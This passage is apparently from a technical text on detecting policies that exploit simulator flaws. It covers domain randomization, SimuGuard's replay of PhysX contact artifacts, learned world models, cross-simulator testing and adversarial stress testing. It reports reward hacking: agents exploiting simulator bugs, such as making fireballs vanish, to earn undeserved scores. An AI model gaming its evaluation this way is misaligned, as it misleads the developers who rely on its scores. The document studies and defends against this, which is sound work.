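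Those results also depend on how the policies learned. Jain and colleagues tested policies that imitate demonstrations, mostly from real robots, and gave them only brief extra training on simulated demonstrations. That training improved the predictions, but too much of it made them worse. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark from the company X Square Robot, reports a correlation of 0.84 for a model trained only on real data. Such policies have had little opportunity to find a simulator's flaws, whereas Habitat's agents had trained in their simulator for hundreds of millions of steps to maximize reward. A developer who starts training policies in one of the newer simulators would therefore need to repeat the paired test on them.

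## Rerunning a robot's actions under changed physics

Paired tests like Kadian's take many hours on a real robot, and for many plans they aren't possible. A developer can learn some of the same things from the simulator alone by changing its physics. During training, the developer can require a plan to work in many versions of the simulator, so that a trick that needs one particular version earns little reward. This discourages some exploits but doesn't identify them. After training, a tester can rerun a finished plan with one thing changed to see what its success depends on, as Kadian's team did when they turned sliding off. A rerun can identify an exploit if the tester changes the right thing.

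### Training over many versions

Researchers in evolutionary robotics had the idea in the 1990s. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995), they simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, and measured how much the readings of its real sensors and motors varied. They then evolved controllers in the simulator with no noise, the measured amount, or double that amount. They did five runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp. They loaded the controllers onto the real robot and judged by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match was best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise.

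Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, turned this into a procedure. The programmer first chooses a "base set" of interactions to model with some care, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. The simulator also needs many other values to run, which the programmer has to make up. Jakobi calls these the "implementation aspects" and expects a controller that relies on them to fail on the real robot. The programmer therefore varies them so much from trial to trial that no controller can reliably score well by using them. The base set also needs some variation, so that controllers tolerate small inaccuracies. Jakobi used very crude simulators of this kind to evolve controllers for two robots, one that performed a simple memory task and one that steered toward a triangle instead of a square. Both worked robustly in the real world.

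The modern form is domain randomization, which searches for the policy with the best average score over many versions of the simulator. Before each training run, the program randomly picks new values for masses, friction, delays and other settings.

Averaging a plan's scores over versions of the simulator with different physics stops an exploit only if it fails in enough of them. Suppose an ordinary plan scores 1 in every version, while an exploit scores 4 where it works and 0 elsewhere. The ordinary plan has the higher average only if the exploit works in fewer than a quarter of the versions. An exploit that works in half of them averages 2 and still wins. A stricter method, EPOpt, trains on the worst-scoring fifth of the versions. To win under EPOpt, the same exploit would have to work in more than 85 percent of all versions, because at 85 percent the worst fifth has three scores of 0 for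 every score of 4 and averages 1, which ties the ordinary plan. Muratore and colleagues found that EPOpt performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under hard ones, such as low friction.

The result also depends on the ranges, which people usually choose by hand. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained a one-legged and a two-legged robot in one simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. Compared with the default ranges, ranges chosen by an optimizer raised the average score by 102 percent for the one-legged robot and 80 percent for the two-legged one. But the optimizer needed repeated trials in the target environment, which simulators are often used to avoid.

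Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that domain randomization can work without any real trials. Under certain conditions, the reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the real world grows more slowly than the length of the run. Their proofs assume that one of the simulator's versions matches the real world. They also show that memory helps, because a policy that can use its earlier observations can identify which version it is in and adapt. Such a policy could exploit a simulator flaw only in the versions that have it and behave normally in the others. It might then do well on the real robot, even though its average score in simulation was inflated.

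### SPOTA's stopping rule

More versions reduce the simulation optimization bias, but the developer still has to decide how many are enough. Muratore and colleagues built an algorithm called SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment) to make that decision. In each round it estimates the optimality gap, a policy's shortfall from the best one:

1. Draw a few simulators at random (five in the first round) and train a candidate policy on them.
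2. Draw new simulators and train a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate. Repeat this until there are 20 references.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's simulators, with identical starting positions and sensor noise, and subtract the candidate's score from the reference's.
4. Average the differences and calculate an upper bound on the gap.
5. Stop if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, draw more simulators and train a new candidate.

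The references have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If the candidate scores nearly as well there, it has not become too specialised to its own simulators. A negative difference, where the reference scores lower than the candidate, means the reference was poorly trained. SPOTA then looks for another reference that does better in that simulator, and counts the difference as zero if there is none.

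For the bound, the program draws 1,000 new samples from the measured differences, with repeats allowed, and averages each sample. If Ḡ is the average of the original differences and Q the 5th percentile of the 1,000 averages, then

upper bound = 2Ḡ − Q

For example, if the average difference is 40 and the 5th percentile is 34, the bound is 46. The true gap should lie below the bound about 95 percent of the time, provided the references are close to the best possible policies. The check requires a lot of simulation. With these settings, four-fifths of the simulated experience goes into the references and only a fifth into training the candidate.

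The team tried SPOTA on a ball balancer, in which two motors tilt a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and a cart-pole, in which a moving cart keeps a pole upright. For the ball balancer, they randomized 21 parameters, including the ball's mass, the friction and a delay of up to 60 milliseconds between a command and its effect. Each of up to 2,000 steps on this machine earns at most 1 point. They set the threshold at 50 points for the ball balancer, and the final bound was 46.42. For the cart-pole, the threshold was 60 and the final bound was 55.14.

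Each policy then ran 40 times on the real ball balancer and 10 times on the real cart-pole, without further training. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two runs on the ball balancer and in every run on the cart-pole. Policies trained with SPOTA mostly succeeded, but so did those trained with EPOpt, which uses randomization without SPOTA's stopping rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence for randomization than for the stopping rule.

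### An error that every version shares

SPOTA compares policies only within its own family of simulators. Suppose every simulated ball balancer had a bug that gave 300 extra points to any policy that shook the plate. The candidate would probably learn to shake it, and so would the references, because they start from the candidate. All of them would get the 300 points, the differences between their scores would be near zero, and SPOTA would stop with a small estimated gap.

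The estimate assumes that the real system lies within the randomized range, and the real cart-pole may have fallen outside it. All the policies lost more performance on the cart-pole than on the ball balancer, and Muratore and colleagues suspect effects the simulator left out, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. Widening the range of friction values doesn't help if the simulator doesn't model gear wear. To find such an error, a tester has to examine individual runs.

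### The can that flew out of the basket

SimuGuard, which Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, reruns the actions of simulated robot arms under changed physics. In one case from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark that runs on the physics engine PhysX, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can into a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

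A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the jump happened between two frames. But the can weighed 10 grams and gained about 2.4 joules with no physical source, so the energy alarm described earlier would have detected the error.

Before each physics step, SimuGuard stores the commands to the robot's joints. After the step, it stores the position and speed of every object, along with every contact and its depth. Recording adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to each RoboTwin step but doesn't disturb the simulation. In the SimuGuard team's check, all 59 tracked objects moved identically with the recorder on and off.

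A detector then searches the recording in three stages:

- **Contact.** It looks for an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. Gravity alone changes it by only about 0.04. The object must also travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free for a moment or stay in violent contact with its container.
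- **Gravity.** An object that the robot drops into a bin also moves fast after a contact. The detector calculates the speed √(2g·Δz) that a fall from height Δz would produce, and keeps the event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast. A 10-centimetre drop gives 1.4 metres per second, so the object would have to exceed 2.1. The can would have had to fall about 25 metres to reach its speed.
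- **Carrier.** If the robot shoves a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves too. The detector drops the event unless the object moved at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever the robot was pushing.

Zhou and colleagues call an event that passes all three stages a contact artifact. Five robotics engineers watched 40 clips of such events from the can task and judged the motion in 37 of them physically implausible. They found nothing implausible in 20 clips of other fast motion. The detector did much worse on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where only 26 and 30 percent of the flagged episodes that a reviewer checked were real artifacts. On those benchmarks, it is useful only for selecting episodes for a person to watch.

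### Replaying the run with one change

To find out whether an artifact determined a run's outcome, the tester has to repeat the run without the artifact. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and sends the robot the recorded commands from the first step. The replay then matches every stored number in the recording bit for bit. In one check, SimuGuard reproduced 96 failed runs totaling 2.42 million steps.

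A replay has to start from the beginning because PhysX cannot fully restore a saved state once objects touch. When the team tried to restore one, the objects ended up millimetres to centimetres away from where they had been. A replay also needs to include how far the robot was told to open its gripper, because RoboTwin's success test uses that number. Without it, only 7 of 12 replays on a bowl-stacking task had the right outcome.

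Once the replay is exact, the tester can change one setting, and any difference in the outcome must come from that change. To produce its scores, the team limited PhysX to pushing overlapping objects apart at no more than 1 metre per second. This cap applied only to the object that had flown off, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact until 0.2 seconds after it. The robot repeated its recorded movements, and the team used the benchmark's own test to judge whether the run succeeded.

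The timing of the cap matters. Applying it from the first step instead also turned the only two can-task failures without an artifact into successes. The cap must have changed something else about those runs, so this version of the test could not isolate the artifact's effect.

A successful rescue doesn't identify the cause, either. Applying the cap to every object from just before the artifact to the end of the run turned 18 of 21 failures on the can task into successes. Making the can ten times heavier rescued 14 of them. In new runs, the heavier can raised LingBot-VA's success rate from 74 to 96 percent. It helped because a heavier can doesn't fly as far, but a tester who had varied only the mass might have concluded that the mass was wrong.

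### One wrong constant

The recordings showed that PhysX was reporting overlaps that did not exist. When an artifact began on the can task, PhysX typically reported that the can and the basket overlapped by 21.5 millimetres. But the can had moved less than 1 millimetre in that step, and in the 35 episodes that the team traced, the two pieces reported as overlapping were typically 15 millimetres apart.

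PhysX finds the closest points of two shapes with an algorithm that builds small triangles. A triangle that is nearly a straight line causes numerical trouble, so the program discards it. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, discards a triangle with corners a, b and c when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. For a right triangle whose two short sides have length L, the left side is L⁴, so the program discards every such triangle with sides shorter than about 1.9 centimetres. Many of these are perfectly good triangles, and the pieces of a thin basket wall are small enough to produce them. The algorithm then stops early with the wrong points, and PhysX can pick the wrong face of the wall. It adds the gap to the thickness of the wall and reports the sum as an overlap.

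The engine tries to remove the overlap within one step. Moving 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second, close to the change of 4.4 metres per second that the team measured.

PhysX 5.4.0 had already lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which corresponds to sides of about a third of a millimetre. Zhou and colleagues fed the recorded positions of 20 false contacts into PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. The code reproduced all 20 with the old threshold and none with the new one, while four real contacts kept their depth.

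Neither mass nor friction enters this calculation, so training over many masses and friction values would not have removed the error from any version. The team also placed the can in the basket at 300 positions, almost all of them with a real overlap, to see how the engine removes one. It threw the can out from 91 percent of the positions at the normal mass and from 90 percent at ten times that mass. (A different engine, MuJoCo, did so from only 5 percent, and such disagreement can itself serve as a test.)

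### Mostly undeserved failures

The artifacts were concentrated in five tasks in which the robot puts an object into a thin-walled container. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one. The team also tested a second policy, HyVLA. For the five tasks, the table shows the results of using the short cap to replay every run that contained an artifact.

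| | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 260 | 100 |
| Failures with an artifact | 40 of 44 | 6 of 10 |
| Of these, successes on replay | 21 | 4 |
| Successes with an artifact | 19 of 216 | 4 of 90 |
| Of these, failures on replay | 10 | 3 |
| Original success rate | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Corrected success rate | 87.3% | 91.0% |

The corrected rate adds the failures that became successes and subtracts the successes that became failures. For LingBot-VA, that is (216 + 21 − 10)/260.

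These flaws mostly caused the policy to fail, whereas an exploit would help it succeed. Even RoboTwin's scripted demonstration, which uses the exact position of every object, was affected. It failed in 22 scenes of the can task, and 16 of those failures contained an artifact. The benchmark tests a policy only in scenes where the demonstration succeeds, so the flaws also affected which scenes were used for testing.

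The team then changed the threshold in a copy of the engine and ran the policies again, letting them choose new actions. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, up from 89 in the original engine, and runs with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference, with 719 successes in 780 runs instead of 721. HyVLA improved from 269 to 290 successes in 300 runs on the container tasks.

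The flaw could still have misled someone choosing a policy. In the original engine, HyVLA had the highest score of five models, but it came fourth on a real robot.

### How a rerun exposes an undeserved win

The runs that succeeded with an artifact are closer to an exploit. On the can task, for example, the engine sometimes threw the can into the air and it landed back in the basket. Of LingBot-VA's 19 successful runs with an artifact, 10 failed when rerun with the cap, which kept the object from shooting away. Three of HyVLA's four such runs also failed, and its score fell from 80 to 75 percent on the can task and from 90 to 85 percent on stacking three bowls.

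A failure on replay counts as evidence only if ordinary successful runs still succeed under the same change. Zhou and colleagues checked this by applying the cap to successful runs without an artifact, at the moment the gripper first touched an object. All 106 LingBot-VA runs and all 17 HyVLA runs still succeeded. The 10 failures among the 19 runs are therefore very unlikely to be a side effect of the cap.

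The failed replays show that those particular successes depended on the artifact, but not that the whole policy is an exploit. After the can flew up, the policy may have moved the arm in response, and the replay repeats that response even though the can is now somewhere else. LingBot-VA succeeded in all 20 runs of the can task in the repaired engine, where it could react to what happened. If a planner had instead learned to score by pressing cans against the wall until the engine threw them, nearly all of its successes would contain an artifact and most would fail on replay. It would also do badly in new runs after the repair.

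The team also found a flaw that would be more useful to such a planner. On RoboLab, objects sometimes stuck to a fully open gripper. In one run, a drill hung from a single finger beyond the edge of the table. A planner could use this flaw to carry objects it had never properly grasped, which no real robot could do.

The detector had missed this flaw because the objects moved no faster than the hand. A person found it while watching 100 RoboLab episodes that the detector had not flagged. The team then wrote a separate rule, which flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, an object touches only the fingers and then travels at least 10 centimetres with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The team checked 20 of the flagged episodes and found that the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it in 10.

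Only 5 of the 179 flagged episodes were successes, so the policies gained little from the flaw. If many of a planner's successes were flagged, a tester would want to rerun them without the sticking, but that isn't possible until the team repairs the cause. For now, a tester can reject a suspicious success by watching it but cannot measure how much of the planner's score depends on the flaw.

### Sound plans that fail a rerun

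A small change can break a trained policy, so EA's testers could not rely on a replay against their repaired goalkeeper. For the same reason, a sound plan can fail when rerun under changed physics and be wrongly flagged as an exploit.

Recorded robot commands are an extreme case because they can't adapt. The team replayed all 260 LingBot-VA runs on the container tasks in the repaired engine. Of the 19 successes with an artifact, 9 failed on replay (about 47 percent), compared with 27 of the 197 successes without one (about 14 percent). The new threshold also slightly changes ordinary contacts, including those during a grasp, so the objects gradually drift from their recorded positions. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the original run relied on an artifact.

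The same commands would probably fail on a real robot too, because nothing is in exactly the same position each time. That is a good reason not to use them as a fixed plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan exploited the simulator. The policy that produced the commands may be sound.

A change that lasts too long can also make a sound policy look like an exploit. When the team kept the cap on for entire runs and let LingBot-VA choose new actions, its success rate at placing various objects in a basket fell from 90 to 50 percent. Only 2 of the 20 runs with the original settings had contained an artifact, so losing the help of artifacts can't explain the drop. The cap had interfered with something the task needs. When the team repaired the threshold and left the cap off, the policy succeeded in all 20 runs.

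Letting the policy react avoids the problem of outdated commands but adds randomness. LingBot-VA picks its actions partly at random, and in 15 of 37 scenes of the can task it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. In another experiment, the team took the 21 failures that contained an artifact, replayed each until one second before the artifact, and then handed control back to the policy. Of the 21, 10 became successes with the physics unchanged and 15 with a limit on the object's speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tester who reruns a policy once under changed physics and gets a different result can't tell whether the new physics or the new actions caused it. Separating the two takes many runs under both the old and the new physics.

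## Testing a policy in a second simulator

Rerunning a policy in the same simulator with changed physics can miss a flaw, because the tester may not think to change the part that is wrong. A second simulator, written separately, usually has different errors. For example, the can rarely flew out of the basket in MuJoCo but usually did in PhysX. If a policy succeeds in one simulator and fails in another, at least one of them is simulating it incorrectly. If it succeeds in both, it may be sound, or both simulators may contain an error that helps it. Success in both is therefore stronger evidence when the two simulators are rarely wrong in the same cases.

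### Simulators learned from recordings

Testing in a second simulator matters most when the first is a neural network. Developers build such a simulator by recording a system in action and training a network to predict the next state from the recent states and actions. They then feed each prediction back into the network to get the next one, producing a simulated run called a rollout. A policy can train entirely on rollouts. However, the network is reliable only in situations like the recorded ones, and a policy trained to maximize reward soon reaches others.

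*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a later version of *World Models* (2018), describes an agent that exploited flaws in its simulator. In the game, monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the agent scores one point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers trained a network on recordings of random play to simulate the game, then trained the agent inside it. The agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear, which doesn't happen in the real game.

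Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agents at several settings of "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They then ran the agents in the original game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the end in the learned simulator, but in the game it scored slightly below the 210 of an agent that moved at random. A developer who had only the simulated scores would have chosen this agent, even though it did worst in the game. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the network harder to manipulate, much as Jakobi's noise did for robot simulators.

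The agent could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

### Why errors grow

Singh (2026) made the same kind of comparison for a walking robot in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. The learned simulator was the Robotic World Model, which Li, Krause and Hutter published in 2025 for the four-legged ANYmal D. It describes the robot with 45 numbers, such as its speed, tilt and the angle of each joint, and predicts them 50 times per simulated second. Policies train on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

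Suppose every prediction adds a new error δ, and the network multiplies whatever error is already there by a factor a. After h steps the total is

error = δ · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(h−1))

Singh measured the growth by starting two copies of a simulator from almost identical internal states and giving both the same commands. In networks trained to predict only one step ahead, the gap between the copies grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, so *a* is about 1.012. In networks trained on eight of their own predictions in a row, the gap shrank at a rate of 0.43 per second, so *a* is about 0.991. After 100 steps, the formula gives a total error of about 195δ for the one-step networks and 67δ for the eight-step networks.

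The formula crudely assumes that all the errors push in the same direction, but the measured errors followed a similar pattern. Networks trained on one step had a 14 percent smaller error after one step than those trained on eight, but a 2.6 times larger error after 100 steps. A developer who checked only the next prediction would have picked the networks that were less accurate over 100 steps.

### Eighty falls in eighty episodes

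Singh built the second simulator in MuJoCo, modeling the robot from the manufacturer's description and fitting its motors, friction and contacts to the recorded walking. Before using it to judge new policies, Singh ran the developers' own walking policy in it, and the robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. Without this control, a fall under a new policy could have meant that no policy can make the robot walk in the MuJoCo model.

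Singh then trained policies in three rebuilt versions of the learned simulator, each a single network trained on the developers' published recording. When the policies ran in their own learned simulators, at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes, or about one, ended in a fall. In MuJoCo, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

A policy trained in the developers' original network fell in 10 percent of its MuJoCo episodes, and later ones fell in roughly a third. The first policy had earned an imagined reward of only 2.07, while the three that always fell had earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. These rewards are not strictly comparable because each policy earned its reward in a different simulator, but picking the policy with the highest reward would have meant picking one that cannot walk.

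The recording explains most of this. It contains 200 seconds of trotting and no falls, so the part of the simulator that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. Singh also gave the rebuilt simulators the true history leading up to falls in MuJoCo, and they predicted at most 12 percent of those falls within 0.2 seconds. In effect, a robot could do almost anything in these simulators without falling over.

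The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the original network. A developer can calculate this distance without a second simulator, but Singh used it only to explain the failures afterwards, so its value as a warning is still unknown.

Singh worked alone, tested one robot with one gait on flat ground, and ran nothing on hardware. The MuJoCo model is also not very accurate. When Singh replayed commands from a simulator recording in it, within two seconds its predictions were worse than assuming that the robot's state never changes. The 80 falls therefore show that two imperfect simulators give completely different results. The main reason to trust the MuJoCo result is that the developers' policy could walk in that simulator.

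### Better predictions, worse policies

A more accurate learned simulator does not always produce better policies. Singh tested this by training the developers' original network a little further on data from the MuJoCo model and saving 18 copies at different stages. All 18 predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Singh then trained two or three policies in each copy and ran them in MuJoCo. Thirteen of the 18 copies failed, meaning that most of their policies scored below 0.15. On this scale, standing still scores 0.07 and the developers' policy scores 0.94.

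The three copies with the smallest one-step error were all failures. Longer predictions may be a better guide for choosing copies, since only 2 of the 18 predicted more accurately than the original 100 steps ahead, but the sample was too small to tell. Not every failure was an exploit. Some policies stayed upright but did not follow their commands, and training broke down for a few.

Disagreement between predictions of the next state may also be a warning. The developers' original network has five output branches that each make this prediction. A follow-up method subtracts the disagreement between the branches from the reward, so that policies avoid situations the simulator hasn't learned to predict.

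On the recorded walking, this disagreement ranked the errors well but greatly understated their size. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90. If the spread between the branches were an accurate standard deviation, 68 percent of outcomes would fall within it, but only 4.6 percent did. To cover 68 percent, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. A developer can correct for a constant factor by increasing the penalty, but not for one that grows during the run.

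The branches understate the error partly because they aren't independent. They share 89 percent of their parameters, so an error in the shared part affects all five predictions and causes no disagreement among them. The program also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every branch. When Singh let each branch continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. Separately trained networks also did better, but they still greatly understated the error.

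These figures may make the original network look better than it is, because it may have trained on the same recording. The three simulators whose policies always fell had only one branch each, so there was no disagreement between branches to measure. Singh also rebuilt the simulator with five branches. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell in every MuJoCo episode.

The most promising check that needed little compute was to run the developers' trusted policy inside each learned simulator. The better that policy followed its commands in a simulator, the better new policies trained there tended to walk in MuJoCo, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Singh cautions that the check may only measure how far each copy had moved from the original network. The check also requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

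### Learning where a simulator is accurate

A comparison at the end of training can reject a policy but doesn't help the planner find a better one. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a way to use a few comparisons during the search. They evolved gaits for a small four-legged robot whose controller had only two adjustable numbers. On average, the best gait in simulation covered 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds there, but only 411 on the real robot.

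With so few settings, the team could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. The simulator was badly wrong about some of its fastest gaits, but it was accurate in one region that contained many good ones. The team's "transferability approach" is designed to find such a region with about ten robot trials. It uses those trials to predict how closely the simulator will match reality for other gaits, then searches for gaits that are both fast and likely to match. The resulting gaits did better on the robot than those from any other method the team tried, although they were not the fastest possible.

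Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where a simulator fails is easier than building one that doesn't fail. For instance, if a simulator sometimes makes robots bounce impossibly high, a simple height limit can identify those runs.

A slower, more accurate simulator could replace the robot in this method. But the planner would then have searched in both simulators, so a developer would need a third for an independent test.

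### Humanoid robots and the second engine

Developers of humanoid robots now routinely use a second physics engine. They train a policy in a simulator such as Isaac Gym, which is fast because it runs on graphics processors, then test it in MuJoCo before trying it on the robot. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) follows this order and calls it established practice. *Booster Lab* (2026) adds a third simulator, Webots.

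Many policies pass this test easily. In *SONIC-K1* (2026), a small humanoid stayed upright in 98.7 percent of test motions in its training simulator and 98.4 percent in MuJoCo. The policy in *GLoRI* (2026), trained in Isaac Gym, completed 97 percent of familiar motions and 94 percent of new ones in MuJoCo without further training. *GBC* (2025) cites a similar success to conclude that its policy is "not overfitted" to the training simulator. This conclusion is reasonable for quirks of the training simulator that MuJoCo doesn't have, but the test can't detect whether the policy relies on errors that both simulators share.

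A pass is also weaker evidence if the developers have already used MuJoCo to improve the policy. Booster Lab's procedure allows this, since developers can change the training settings and train again after a failure in MuJoCo or Webots.

Some policies depend on their training engine. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid policies in one or several simulators and tested them in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. Training in Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis together raised the success rate in MuJoCo by 52.8 percent compared with training in Isaac Sim alone. In *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, Boeing and Braunl (2012) had already proposed evolving controllers in several simulators at once.

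Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any single one, assuming that some mixture comes closer to the real world than each simulator does alone. This assumption can fail when all the simulators leave out the same effect.

The second simulator can also be too lenient. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), a four-legged robot's feet drifted in MuJoCo. Adjusting the friction almost eliminated the slipping and reduced the measured error, but the paper attributes the improvement to unrealistic grip rather than a better policy. A tester who keeps adjusting the second simulator until the policy passes learns very little from the test.

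A tester can check the second simulator against the real machine, as *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) does with its MuJoCo model. The test can also reproduce other parts of the real robot's setup. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) ran each policy 100 times in MuJoCo through the software that controls the real robot, and gave the policy an estimate of the robot's position instead of the exact position that a simulator can provide. Such a test can expose a policy that relies on information the real robot lacks, even if both simulators have the same physics.

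*LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trains policies on a version of MuJoCo, so an independent test of them would need an engine other than MuJoCo.

The second simulator can also be a learned one. The simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave scores that closely followed real performance on four tasks but were slightly too high. But the policies tested imitated demonstrations, so they had less opportunity to exploit the simulator than Singh's policies did.

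When two simulators disagree, the tester still has to find out which one is wrong. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites a comparison that ran a pedestrian detection system through the same driving scenarios in two simulators and found inconsistent safety violations. The paper proposes testing in several simulators together because the results depend so heavily on which one is used.

### Programs that failed together

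Software engineers have tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran the 27 finished versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

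The versions were very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed.

Some pairs were much worse than average. Version 8, written at the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, written at the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall. A tester who used version 20 to check version 8 could have noticed these failures only if the two gave different wrong answers. Other pairs never failed together, so the choice of second program mattered a great deal.

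Some parts of the problem were hard, and several students independently made the same mistake there. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for the shared mistakes.

Supporters of writing several versions of a program disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered only one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

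Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing also cannot show that very reliable programs fail independently. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 runs, independent failures would coincide only once in 10 billion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models make additional versions cheap to write, which makes the question practical again. If one model writes both simulators, it could easily make the same mistake in both.

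Physics engines can share deliberate simplifications as well as mistakes. The table's left column lists simplifications that Aljalbout and colleagues describe as common in robot simulators. The right column gives example plans that could pass in every simulator with the same simplification but fail on a real robot.

| Common simplification | Plan that could benefit |
|---|---|
| Rigid bodies that never bend or vibrate | A gait that slams its feet into the ground |
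| Ideal joints without play or internal springs | Fast reversals that need exact joint positions |
| Contact at single points, with simplified friction | A grip on the very edge of an object |
| A battery that always delivers full voltage | Many violent accelerations in a row |
| No heat or wear | Running the motors at their limit for an hour |

Two combat models can share assumptions. Both may take a missile's range from the same public source, give each side perfect knowledge of the other's position, or use an enemy who never changes tactics. A plan that depends on any of these assumptions will do well in both models, however different their code is.

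Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers deliberately make backup systems different rather than relying on chance. The designers look for ways all the copies could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. A tester can choose a second simulator the same way, by first working out what the plan's success depends on. A different flight model with the same cone-shaped gun would be a poor choice for testing Heron's head-on attack.

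## Searching for the scenario in which a plan fails

A plan can pass in two simulators because nobody tried the rare situation in which it fails. Domain randomization may also miss that situation because it draws conditions at random. Another approach is to have a second AI agent, called an adversary, choose the conditions and to reward it when the plan fails.

### Stress-testing a collision-avoidance system

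In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used an adversary to look for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to prevent mid-air collisions. When two aircraft are roughly 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, ACAS X advises the pilots to change or hold their vertical speed, for example to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The team counted a run as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which aviation authorities call a near mid-air collision.

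In the simulator, the adversary controls how both pilots climb, turn and change speed. After ACAS X issues its first advisory, a pilot carries on as before for five seconds and then obeys perfectly, though the adversary still controls the turns and speed.

An adversary that earned rewards only for failures would find useless ones, such as a pilot who swerves into the other aircraft at the last moment, when no system could help. Lee and colleagues therefore also reward likely behaviour. Let s be the current state, x the behaviour chosen at one step, and p(x | s) how likely real pilots are to behave that way, according to a statistical model fitted to US radar data. The rewards are

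each step before the end: log p(x | s)

at the end, after a near collision: R_E

at the end, without one: −d

R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, which lets the search distinguish a near miss from a wide one. Adding the natural logarithms of the steps' probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. Three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a combined probability of 0.01 and score −4.6, while three steps with a combined probability of 0.1 score −2.3. If the bonus is large enough, the adversary prioritizes finding a failure, then finding the most likely way to reach one.

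The adversary controls an encounter by picking seeds for the simulator's random number generators. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator is too complicated for the adversary to set each turn and climb directly. A seed is a number that fixes all the random draws that follow, so a list of seeds reproduces an entire encounter. Using seeds also let the team test ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. To return to an earlier moment, the search replays the seeds from the start. It tries many sequences, extends those that have earned high rewards, and gives a bonus to seeds it has rarely tried.

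### What the search found

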